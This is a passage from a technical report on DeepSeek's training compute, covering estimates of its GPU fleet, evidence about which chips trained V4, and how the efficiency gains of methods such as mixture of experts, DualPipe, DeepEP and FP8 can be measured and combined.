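The most widely quoted estimate of DeepSeek's total resources comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. In an article by Patel and colleagues published on 31 January 2025, the firm said it believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions. The two companies share the chips, which are spread across several locations and used for trading, research, training and serving models.

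SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers, which DeepSeek shares with its parent, at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It was also confident that DeepSeek itself had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

SemiAnalysis explains little about how it arrived at these numbers. Its article introduces the chip counts with "we believe", names no source inside DeepSeek or its suppliers, and refers readers who want more detail to the firm's Accelerator Model, a commercial product. The only public clue is that DeepSeek's job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. As a specialist firm, SemiAnalysis may well have good private information about chip shipments, but readers cannot check its estimate as they can check V3's GPU-hours.

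The headline number is misleading because the chips differ so much in speed. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German news report on the estimate, broke the fleet down by type. The table converts each type into H100 equivalents using peak 16-bit speed. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second, about a third of the H100's speed, and the H20 is between a sixth and a seventh as fast as the H100.

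| Chip | Estimated number | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 |

The H20s are half of the chips but supply only about a sixth of the arithmetic. That share understates their usefulness for serving, where memory matters more. The H20 has fast memory and unrestricted links to neighbouring chips, heise reported. Patel and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek had orders for many of the H20s, so some had probably not arrived when V3 was in training.

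The number 50,000 has also changed meaning as people repeated it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise suggested that he had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. Lambert attributed to Patel an estimate of 50,000 A100 equivalents. In peak arithmetic speed, 50,000 A100s equal about 16,000 H100s, and SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hopper chips equal about 24,500, so the largest of the three versions is about three times the smallest.

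SemiAnalysis's estimate and DeepSeek's GPU-hours can both be right. A company with 20,000 H100s and H800s could train one model on 2,048 of them. The 20,000 chips could supply about 175 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final run would take 1.6 percent of that. Research compute at the top of Lambert's range would take about 6 percent. The chips would then have spent most of their time on trading, serving or other projects, or sitting idle, so dividing the $1.6 billion by the number of models would not give V3's cost.

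Lambert called it deceptive to price V3 at the market rent of its final run. After a reader pointed out that DeepSeek had explicitly said the figure was incomplete, he added a note that he mostly meant the public reaction. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to treating one part of a product's bill of materials as its entire cost. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but DeepSeek never presented the number as a total.

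The size of the fleet does matter to anyone who estimates *f* by comparing whole companies. If DeepSeek nearly matches a competitor with 100,000 H100s, an analyst who believes DeepSeek has only 2,048 chips will infer a gain of about 49-fold. With an estimate of 27,700 H100 equivalents, the inferred gain falls to 3.6-fold. The difference comes entirely from the estimate of physical compute.

### Learning from other companies' models

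DeepSeek may also have saved compute by training on text written by stronger models. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid competitors from training on its outputs. In February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek Shuts Out Nvidia from V4 Model, Gives Huawei Weeks-Long Head Start* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report, the Trump administration alleged that DeepSeek had drawn on American AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

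DeepSeek answered part of this in the R1 paper. It said that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly, but denied deliberately including such text in the last phase of pre-training. These statements are about V3's base model from 2024 and do not address the 2026 allegation, which was about a later model.

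Outsiders can't easily tell whether ChatGPT's answers entered a training set through a web crawl or a deliberate campaign to collect them. Lambert pointed out that these answers are now so common on the web that developers struggle to filter them out, and that developers may not much want to if the text improves their models.

Either way, the borrowed text inflates the measured gain. Write *g* for the gain from DeepSeek's methods and *d* for the factor by which other models' outputs reduced the compute it needed. The comparison with Llama then measures the product:

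*f* = *g* × *d*

If *f* is 11 and *d* is 2, the methods contributed a gain, *g*, of 5.5. A laboratory that copies the published methods gets *g*, but it gets *d* only if it also has outputs from a stronger model, whose owner can try to block access. These outputs are also less useful to a laboratory trying to overtake the model that produced them.

Nobody outside DeepSeek has measured *d* for V3, but it probably varies by benchmark. Most competitors, including Meta, also train on web pages, so the effect of text that V3 picked up from the open web partly cancels in a comparison. Deliberate distillation in post-training could have a larger effect on reasoning tests while using almost no compute, since V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI observed from R1's recipe that a limited amount of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner,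 and suggested that this may be why OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning private. Gains that analysts infer from reasoning benchmarks are therefore the most susceptible to this error.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Flash and Pro. It had disclosed which chip it used to train V3, how many and for how many hours, but Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek's new model has been met with a shrug* noted that V4's technical paper gave no estimate of the training cost. The article took the 16 months between V3 and V4 as a hint that DeepSeek had used a great deal of processing power. The gap is weak evidence of that, because the failed run and the move to Huawei's software account for some of the delay.

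Reports about the hardware conflicted. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Intelligibberish noted that neither the administration nor Reuters explained how DeepSeek got them. Hindustan Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train V4 on Huawei chips and then returned to Nvidia's, which added cost and time. Hugging Face's survey *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that many outlets had reported that DeepSeek trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that DeepSeek had not said so in its own documents.

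Some of the confusion comes from mixing up training and serving. Huawei confirmed on 24 April that its Ascend systems would support V4, and DeepSeek wrote some of V4's low-level code so that the model could run on Chinese chips. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had still trained the model on Nvidia hardware and that the progress with Chinese chips was mainly in serving.

#### Evidence in the published weights

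Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence on 12 November 2026, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, had examined the weights (the learned parameters) that Chinese companies had published for traces of the chips used to train the models.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting values. A number called a seed determines their sequence, so the same seed gives the same values. A GPU divides the work of placing them among parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same values land in positions 1, 41 and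 81. The arrangement therefore differs between Hopper chips, which have 132 cores, the Blackwell B200 and B300, which have 148, and the GB200 and GB300, which have 152.

Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive, for example in the rows for symbols that never occurred in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for matches to these surviving values. By chance, the best match should reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest matches for the six models he linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

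DePue then tested two DeepSeek models on physical chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash exactly, and a Hopper H100 failed to reproduce them. For V3, the H100 reproduced the surviving values and the B300 did not. V4-Pro's traces match the GB200 or GB300, but DePue did not report testing it on a physical chip.

For V3, the finding is consistent with DeepSeek's account but doesn't fully confirm it. The H800, H100 and H200 leave the same traces, so the analysis cannot show whether DeepSeek used the H800s it declared or the unrestricted H100s that SemiAnalysis believes it has. The GPU-hour arithmetic can't show this either, because the H800 and H100 have the same peak speed in the formats used for training.

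#### How strong the Blackwell evidence is

The method identifies the chip that created the starting values. DeepSeek could have started V4 on one kind of chip and trained it on another, and DePue wrote that his results support but do not prove the inference that it was trained on Blackwell. Switching would be an odd choice for a run that large, though DeepSeek could have created the starting values in a small one-off job on borrowed Blackwell chips. AMD's MI300X, which the United States also restricts, can produce the same layout with half or more of its cores switched off. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considered it very unlikely for V4-Pro.

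Independent checking is still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, reported that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but DePue did not name them. Both companies compete with DeepSeek. The public code covered five sets of weights but not V4-Pro, and as of 14 November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. Still, the physical match for V4-Flash is hard to explain as a coincidence, because hundreds of rows agree to the last bit.

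None of this shows that DeepSeek broke the law. The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. Mahadik pointed out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwell chips. The American rule limiting such remote access took effect a week after DePue published and months after V4 came out.

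DePue's estimates of cluster size are much less certain than his identification of the chips. He calculated the compute from each model's active parameters and training tokens, assumed 35 percent utilization, and spread the work over two to three months. This gave 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for V4-Pro, within a possible range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news article about the same analysis, gave 3,000 for V4-Pro, so the published estimate seems to have changed. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reported that the researchers were not confident in these counts.

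If V4-Pro did train on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, it used 2.9 million to 5.4 million GPU-hours. That is one to two times V3's total, but the hours are not comparable because a B300 has 3.5 times the TPP of an H200. An analyst who assumed that DeepSeek was still using Hopper chips could mistake a hardware improvement of up to 3.5 times for better software.

DeepSeek also changed its software between the two models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports removing V3's limit of four servers per token and redesigning how work is split across chips to keep training efficient. Faster links would make removing the limit easier, but better scheduling might also allow it. Without V4's GPU-hours, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

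### Questions that need the final run and questions that need the fleet

The final-run GPU-hours are the right figure for comparing training recipes, if both sides use the same accounting and the same kind of chip. A laboratory that already has V3's methods can also use them to estimate how long a similar run would occupy its cluster. With 2,048 H800s, a comparable token count and similar engineering skill, the run would take about two months. DeepSeek's caveat hardly matters for this estimate, because a laboratory copying the methods does not need to repeat the research.

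The figure is much weaker evidence about whether a laboratory with 2,048 H800s could have *developed* V3. That depends on research compute, which only Lambert's rough multiple and the capacity of the disclosed cluster help to estimate. The final run also can't show how tightly export controls constrain a company, because a laboratory uses its chips for experiments, serving and several models at once. Measuring its effective compute requires the number and type of all its chips, their utilization, and the part of its efficiency gain that came from other companies' models. For DeepSeek, the public record contains a well-checked count of the chip-hours in one run from 2024 and an estimate of the fleet that outsiders cannot check. DeepSeek has not publicly declared which chips it used for V4 or for how many hours.

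## Measuring training optimizations one at a time

Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train as V3, but that ratio reflects every difference between the two runs. To decide which published methods to adopt, a lab needs a separate multiplier for each one, which is the method's compute-equivalent gain, measured in GPU-hours.

Some methods save GPU-hours by lowering the FLOP a run needs, and others by making each chip deliver more FLOP per hour.

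| Method | What it changes | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Fewer operations per token | No fixed limit |
| Multi-token prediction | The model learns more from each token, for slightly more operations | No fixed limit |
| Load balancing | Better predictions, and less waiting for the busiest expert | Depends on how uneven the load was |
| DualPipe | Chips compute while data travels | 2 for the overlap itself |
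| DeepEP | Expert traffic moves faster and occupies fewer processor cores | Depends on the amount of traffic |
| FP8 | Faster matrix multiplication | 2 |

Raising utilization can speed up a run only until the chips reach their peak, a limit that doesn't apply to cutting the number of operations. V3 ran at 39 percent of its chips' 16-bit peak, so perfect utilization in that format would have made the run about 2.6 times faster.

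DeepSeek never measured these multipliers on V3 itself because full-scale ablations would have cost too much, according to Zhao and colleagues. Its engineers tested each method extensively on small models, tuned it briefly on larger ones, and then combined all the methods in a single run. Any multiplier for V3 is therefore an estimate based on smaller models or on timings of the finished system.

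### Fewer operations through mixture of experts

Mixture of experts has the largest multiplier and the widest range of estimates. Sanderson and colleagues cite tests that imply gains of 2.5x and 7x, and V3 needed about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 405B. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a smaller dense model, needed only 1.6 times as many as V3 (394 billion FLOP per token against 250 billion). V3 scored higher than Qwen on most of the tests DeepSeek ran, so a dense model as good as V3 would have needed more operations than Qwen did.

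The match with Llama looks better on a measure that developers have little reason to tune for. DeepSeek tested how well each base model predicted text from the Pile, a public collection of documents. Llama 405B scored 0.542 bits per byte and V3 scored 0.548, where lower is better. V3 was slightly weaker by this measure, so the true gain in operations would be a little under the tenfold ratio.

A mixture of experts has to send tokens between chips, so cutting its operations doesn't necessarily reduce GPU-hours by as much. If that traffic halved each chip's speed, a tenfold reduction in operations would cut GPU-hours only fivefold. DualPipe and DeepEP are designed to prevent this loss.

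### DualPipe, step by step

DeepSeek divided V3's 61 layers into 16 stages and put each stage on its own group of chips. Computation runs forwards through the stages to make predictions, then backwards to work out corrections to the parameters. Engineers split each batch of text into micro-batches so that several stages can work at once.

In most layers, a chip handles a micro-batch in four steps:

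1. It computes attention.
2. It sends each token to the chips that hold the token's experts (the dispatch).
3. The experts do their computation.
4. The experts' results travel back (the combine).

A chip that does these in order has nothing to compute during the second and fourth steps. If computation takes time *C* and communication takes time *K*, the work takes *C* + *K*. DualPipe gives the chip two micro-batches at once, one going forwards and one going backwards. While the tokens of one micro-batch travel, the chip computes on the other. With perfect overlap the work takes only as long as the slower of the two activities, so the multiplier is:

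gain = (*C* + *K*) / max(*C*, *K*)

Overlapping computation and communication gives the largest gain, a factor of 2, when the two take equally long. If computation takes 10 seconds and communication 2, the gain is 12 / 10 = 1.2. If communication takes 20 seconds instead, the gain is 30 / 20 = 1.5, and the chips still wait for data half the time. DeepSeek reported a computation-to-communication ratio of about 1:1, the most favourable case.

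Overlap can also slow the computation. DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores to moving expert traffic, leaving as few as 112 for computation, which can then take up to 18 percent longer. With *C* and *K* both at 10 seconds, the full slowdown means that overlap cuts the total time from 20 seconds to 11.8 instead of 10, and the gain falls from 2 to 1.7.

DualPipe also shortens the idle periods, called bubbles, when chips wait for the pipeline to fill at the start of a training step and drain at the end. It feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, so the chips at the far end get work immediately. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for this idle time. Suppose a forward pass through one stage takes 1 unit of computation, a backward pass takes 2, half of that for parameter gradients, and each pass also spends as long communicating as computing.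 With 16 stages, under the report's formulas, the standard 1F1B schedule leaves 90 units of idle time per step, the improved ZeroBubble schedule leaves 60, and DualPipe leaves 28.

Feeding the pipeline from both ends makes each chip hold two stages of the model, which doubles the memory for parameters. DeepSeek considered this acceptable because it had spread the experts over 64 chips. But in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025), who had also developed ZeroBubble, argue that the doubling is unnecessary. They cut the schedule in half and folded it into a V shape, which removes the second copy of the parameters with almost no drawback. They also found that a different schedule is more efficient when a model does not need to spread experts over many chips, so DualPipe is the wrong schedule for a laboratory training dense models.

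### DeepEP and the traffic it carries

DualPipe works only if communication can run in the background without taking many cores away from computation, which the DeepEP library makes possible. During training, DeepEP sends one copy of a token over InfiniBand to each server that holds some of the token's experts, rather than sending it directly to each expert. The copy goes to the chip that has the same position in that server as the sender has in its own, and that chip immediately forwards it over NVLink to the neighbours that hold those experts. On the way back, the chips in each server add up their experts' results and return a single sum over InfiniBand.

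This routing, together with the limit of four servers per token, reduces the traffic on the slower link. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing tokens in 8-bit numbers, while the results still came back in 16-bit. The size of the saving follows from the model's dimensions. Each token is a list of 7,168 numbers and passes through 58 layers with experts, once forwards and once backwards. In the worst case, that makes:

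4 servers × 7,168 numbers × (1 + 2 bytes) × 2 passes × 58 layers ≈ 10 million bytes per token

For 14.8 trillion tokens on 2,048 chips, each sending 40 gigabytes per second, this traffic takes 21 days to send. The table repeats the calculation without one or both measures.

| | 16-bit dispatch | 8-bit dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Up to eight servers per token | 56 days | 42 days |
| Up to four servers per token | 28 days | 21 days |

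V3's pre-training took 54 days, so without either measure the traffic would have taken longer than the whole run. The engineers also tried sending the results back in a 10-bit format. In tests on dense models it was about as accurate as 16-bit, but converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100 percent to the communication time, so they dropped it.

Zhao and colleagues measured DeepEP at more than 40 gigabytes per second per chip, on 16 to 128 chips. The InfiniBand link has a maximum of 50, so a better library could make transfers at most 1.25 times faster. Once DualPipe overlaps the transfers with computation, speeding them up may not save any time. The number of cores the library occupies then matters more. If it needed 30 cores instead of 20, computation would have 102 left instead of 112 and would take about 10 percent longer.

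Some of DeepSeek's engineering saves money without reducing GPU-hours. Zhao and colleagues compared DeepSeek's network, which gives each of a server's eight chips its own separate set of switches, with a more conventional layout. V3 trained at almost the same speed on both, 272.8 billion tokens a day against 272.5 billion, so the new layout's multiplier in GPU-hours is about 1. A lab building a cluster would still want it because it costs an estimated $4,390 per connection, against $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network.

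### Recovered and added compute

Overlapping communication with computation recovers some of the speed a restricted lab lost to the restriction, and also gives it a speedup that owners of unrestricted chips can get too. Suppose a training step needs 10 seconds of computation on either chip and 4 seconds of communication on the unrestricted one. Cutting the link from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, as Nvidia did with the H800's NVLink, raises the communication time to 9 seconds.

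| | Without overlap | With perfect overlap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chip | 14 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.4 |
| Restricted chip | 19 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.9 |

The software makes the restricted laboratory's training 1.9 times faster. Before adopting it, the laboratory was 1.36 times slower than one with unrestricted chips, so a factor of 1.36 is recovered compute. The remaining factor of 1.4 is added compute, which the other laboratory also gets if it uses the same code. Before the software, 2,048 restricted chips were equivalent to about 1,500 unrestricted ones, and now they are equivalent to 2,048. Better overlap can't raise that number further, because both kinds of chip now spend the whole step computing.

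An optimization can also recover only part of the lost speed. If the restriction had raised communication time to 15 seconds, overlap would shorten the step to 15 seconds, compared with 10 on the unrestricted chip.

V3's case is less clear-cut than the example. Most of the waiting that DualPipe overlapped with computation was for InfiniBand, which the H800's restrictions did not slow. With eight experts spread over four servers, NVLink must forward each arriving token to about two chips. That takes 100 gigabytes per second when InfiniBand delivers 50, which is within the 160 that DeepSeek's NVLink could carry. An H100 cluster on the same network would have waited for InfiniBand too. Much of DualPipe's gain is therefore probably added compute available to anyone training a similar model.

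The H20 differs because the rules left its links fast but cut its arithmetic speed to about 15 percent of the H100's. If a model's communication takes as long as its computation on an H800, then on an H20 with the same network, communication would take only about 15 percent as long as computation. Overlapping the two would speed up training by a factor of at most about 1.15. Scheduling software cannot make up for slow arithmetic, so a laboratory with H20s gains much more from methods that cut operations.

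### FP8 as one factor

FP8 can at most double the speed of arithmetic. DeepSeek's report calls this doubling theoretical and gives several reasons why the real gain is smaller.

DeepSeek kept some operations in higher precision than FP8 because 8-bit errors would have harmed training or because the savings were negligible. These include the attention operators, the routing of tokens to experts and the final output layer.

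The chip's 8-bit hardware also loses accuracy when it adds up many products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test on random matrices, this caused errors of nearly 2 percent when summing 4,096 products. The engineers moved each partial sum to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 numbers to continue the addition in 32-bit. They also scaled the numbers in small groups to keep a few extreme values from reducing the accuracy of the rest. Both measures add data movement, which the hardware was not designed for.

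Converting the numbers also takes time. The chip reads 16-bit values from memory, writes them back in 8-bit, then reads them again to multiply them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips directly support scaling numbers in small groups, so the same published method should give a larger gain on them.

DeepSeek published an ablation that tested how FP8 affects model quality. It trained a model of about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one of about 230 billion on roughly 0.9 trillion, each in both FP8 and a 16-bit format. With FP8, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version. But when DeepSeek scaled some of the numbers in the backward pass in square blocks instead of narrow strips, a 16-billion-parameter model's training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

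Another of DeepSeek's experiments gives a rough idea of how much compute a 0.25 percent difference in loss represents. A test model with 3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.080, and one with 1 billion reached 2.253, which is 8 percent higher. If the larger model used three times the compute, closing a 0.25 percent gap would take about 3.5 percent more compute. Loss falls more slowly in larger models, so V3 could need more than that, but the increase is still small compared with a possible doubling of speed.

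DeepSeek published no step times for 16-bit training, so outsiders can only estimate the speed-up from FP8. If matrix multiplication would have taken 70 percent of a 16-bit training step and FP8 made it twice as fast, the whole step would be 1.54 times as fast. If the extra data movement meant that matrix multiplication was only 1.6 times as fast, the whole step would be 1.36 times as fast.

### Multi-token prediction and load balancing

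DeepSeek also ran ablations of two methods that change how much the model learns. For multi-token prediction, it trained models with and without an additional layer that predicts one token further ahead. For load balancing, it compared its bias adjustment with the older approach, which adds a penalty to the training objective when experts receive uneven loads. It trained small models with 15.7 billion total parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens. It trained large models with 228.7 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens for multi-token prediction and 578 billion for load balancing. GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems, MATH of competition problems and HumanEval of programming tasks.

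| | Multi-token, small | Multi-token, large | Balancing, small | Balancing, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 |
| MMLU | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 | 27.1 → 29.6 | 70.7 → 74.5 |
| MATH | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 | 10.9 → 11.1 | 37.2 → 39.6 |
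| HumanEval | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 |

The multipliers depend heavily on which row one uses. On the Pile, multi-token prediction made almost no difference. It adds one layer to V3's 61, or about 1.6 percent more operations, so by this measure the gain roughly offsets the added compute. The improvements on mathematics and programming are larger, but in the larger model they shrank on both mathematics tests and the MMLU score fell slightly.

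The HumanEval scores are also noisy. The two large baseline models had the same size and nearly the same amount of training, yet they scored 44.5 and 40.2. DeepSeek does not say whether they were otherwise identical. A six-point gain from load balancing is hard to distinguish from the four-point difference between these baselines.

On the Pile, load balancing lowered the large model's loss by 0.6 percent and the small model's by 0.4 percent. At the loss-to-compute conversion rate from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models, these gains are worth 6 to 9 percent more compute. In separate tests on the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models, load balancing lowered the loss by about 0.2 percent, which is worth about 3 percent more compute.

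These figures leave out the effect on speed. All chips that share a layer wait for the one with the busiest expert, so if that chip receives 30 percent more tokens than average, the expert computation takes up to 30 percent longer. Both versions in DeepSeek's experiment used some form of load balancing, so the comparison can't show how much time balancing would save a laboratory that had none.

### Independent tests of the overlap

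DeepSeek's February 2025 code releases let other groups try the methods on their own chips. *DualPipe Explained* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the releases also included DeepGEMM, a library for 8-bit matrix multiplication, and profiling data from DeepSeek's own system.

*Introducing Piper* (2026), from the University of Washington's SyFI Lab, reports one such test. Piper is a training system that lets users write a schedule as a short list of instructions instead of rebuilding the training software. The researchers used it to run the V-shaped version of DualPipe on two models with designs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and compared the throughput with that of other schedules and training frameworks, including Nvidia's Megatron and PyTorch's TorchTitan.

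| Model | Comparison | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Overlap against 1F1B, both in Piper | 13 percent |
| 1 billion parameters | Overlap against 1F1B, both in TorchTitan | 3 percent |
| 9 billion parameters | Overlap against interleaved 1F1B, both in Piper | 10 percent |
| 9 billion parameters | Overlap in Piper against interleaved 1F1B in Megatron | 6 percent |

These gains are far below the theoretical factor of 2, probably because communication took up less of the time. In a profile of one overlapped pair of micro-batches, all the communication took place during computation. If that was true of the whole run, a 13 percent gain means that communication had been adding only about 13 percent to the step. DeepSeek's 1:1 ratio came from a much larger model with its experts spread over eight servers. The tests are therefore weak evidence about the gain for V3, but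 they are a good reason not to apply V3's figures to smaller jobs.

Piper gained four times as much as TorchTitan from the same published schedule, and this gap has a different cause. SyFI Lab's researchers attribute it to TorchTitan's software unintentionally making the forward and backward work wait for each other. Megatron does not support the V-shaped schedule, but in the 9-billion-parameter results its mature, optimized low-level routines offset about 4 of the 10 percentage points that Piper gained from overlap. A laboratory that left Megatron for a better schedule would lose those routines unless it rewrote them.

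### Why the multipliers do not multiply

Training optimizations used together often produce a much smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying 2 for FP8, 2 for overlap and a few more factors can therefore greatly overstate the total. In one experiment, methods whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7 produced a combined gain of 7.9.

#### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, expresses this as a formula. If a method makes a share *p* of the running time *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by:

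1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Zhao and colleagues published the time for each part of one V3 training step, which processes about 63 million tokens.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped forward and backward work | 13.95 | 70% |
| Forward work on its own | 1.13 | 6% |
| Backward work on its own | 2.47 | 12% |
| Idle time (bubbles) | 2.06 | 10% |
| Updating the parameters | 0.29 | 1% |
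| Whole step | 19.93 | 100% |

Removing all the remaining idle time would make the step only 1.12 times faster. Doubling the speed of the overlapped work would make the step 1.54 times faster, and making that work infinitely fast would make the step only 3.3 times faster.

The same table gives a rough estimate of how much overlap alone sped up V3's training. With all 132 cores available, the computation in the overlapped part would have taken about 11.8 seconds. If communication had then taken another 11.8 seconds, the step would have needed 29.6 seconds, and overlap made it 1.5 times faster. If the routing limit and the 8-bit dispatch had already cut communication to half the length of computation, as the traffic calculation suggests, the gain was about 1.2 times. Both figures are well short of 2, though they leave out the idle time that DualPipe saved.

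#### Shared bottlenecks

Several of DeepSeek's methods address the same delay. Suppose V3's computation takes 48 days, which is roughly its 54-day run minus the idle time, and its traffic would take 56 days without either traffic measure. If the computation and traffic happen one after the other, the run takes 104 days. The figures below assume perfect overlap between the two and worst-case traffic.

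| Method added | Length of run | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of four servers per token | 76 days | 1.37 |
| 8-bit dispatch | 90 days | 1.16 |
| Overlap | 56 days | 1.86 |
| All three together | 48 days | 2.17 |

The separate gains multiply to 2.9, but the combined gain is 2.2 because the methods remove some of the same waiting time. Each method's gain therefore depends on which others a laboratory already uses. The four-server limit gives a gain of 1.37 on its own, but none in this calculation once a laboratory has overlap and 8-bit dispatch, because the 42 days of traffic can already run during the 48 days of computation.

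Methods can also reinforce each other. For example, a job with 10 days of computation and 10 of traffic takes 20 days if they run one after the other and 10 if they overlap. Once they overlap, doubling the speed of computation or halving the traffic saves no time by itself, because the other still takes 10 days. Doing both cuts the job to 5 days, a total gain of 4x. Applied separately to the original job, the three methods give gains of 2x, 1.33x and 1.33x, which multiply to only about 3.6x.

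Different kinds of traffic also compete for the network. Besides moving tokens between experts, chips must regularly combine the corrections computed by several copies of the model. *Piper* (2026), the paper on SyFI Lab's system, describes the tradeoff in scheduling the two. They can slow each other if they run at once, but if they take turns, the less urgent one can hold up work that other chips are waiting for. Splitting the transfers into smaller pieces reduces this interference but makes each transfer less efficient. An improvement to either kind of traffic can therefore help less in a full training run than in a separate test.

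#### Baselines that already include the methods

A multiplier applies only to a laboratory that was not already using the method. Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, released the mixture-of-experts model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, weeks before V3. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (*Whack-a-Chip*, 2024) found in the model's public code and documentation that Tencent had trained it on H20s with 16-bit arithmetic. Tencent used DeepSpeed, a free library from Microsoft, to split the model across many chips.

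Tencent therefore already had the method with the largest multiplier when DeepSeek published its report. It had also switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which Gupta and colleagues put at up to 2.5 times faster on Nvidia's A100. Of the methods that raise chip speed, mainly FP8 and overlap remained. On an H20, perfect overlap and a full doubling from FP8 would together make training at most 2.3 times faster, and the losses described above would reduce that gain.

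## Measuring serving optimizations

A lab with a fixed stock of chips uses the same GPUs to serve users, generate practice answers for reinforcement learning and run experiments, so any chips that faster serving frees can go to training the next model. In early 2025, according to The Decoder, DeepSeek used all the servers in its serving pool to answer users at peak hours and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell.

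### Chips freed by faster serving

Suppose a share *p* of a laboratory's fleet serves models, and new software multiplies the throughput of those chips by *t*. Serving the same number of tokens then takes 1/*t* as many chips, which frees:

chips freed = fleet × *p* × (1 − 1/*t*)

A lab that has 10,000 chips and uses 40 percent of them for serving frees 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2,000 chips by doubling its serving throughput. Doubling it again frees only another 1,000. The table shows the effect of one doubling for labs that use a larger or smaller share of their chips for serving.

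| Share of 10,000 chips that serves | Chips freed | Chips for other work | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 9,000 → 9,500 | 1.06 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 6,000 → 8,000 | 1.33 |
| 70% | 3,500 | 3,000 → 6,500 | 2.17 |

A lab with few users gains little, unless it generates a lot of reinforcement-learning data, since generating that data uses the same software and counts toward *p*. The formula also assumes a fixed number of tokens. If cheaper serving attracts more use, some of the freed chips go to serving it.

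On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek described its serving system for V3 and R1 in a post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a cloud company's post, reproduces DeepSeek's figures. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, the two models occupied an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, with eight H800s in each. The average is 1,814 chips, nearly as many as the 2,048 that trained V3. If the software had been half as fast, serving would have needed another 1,814 chips.

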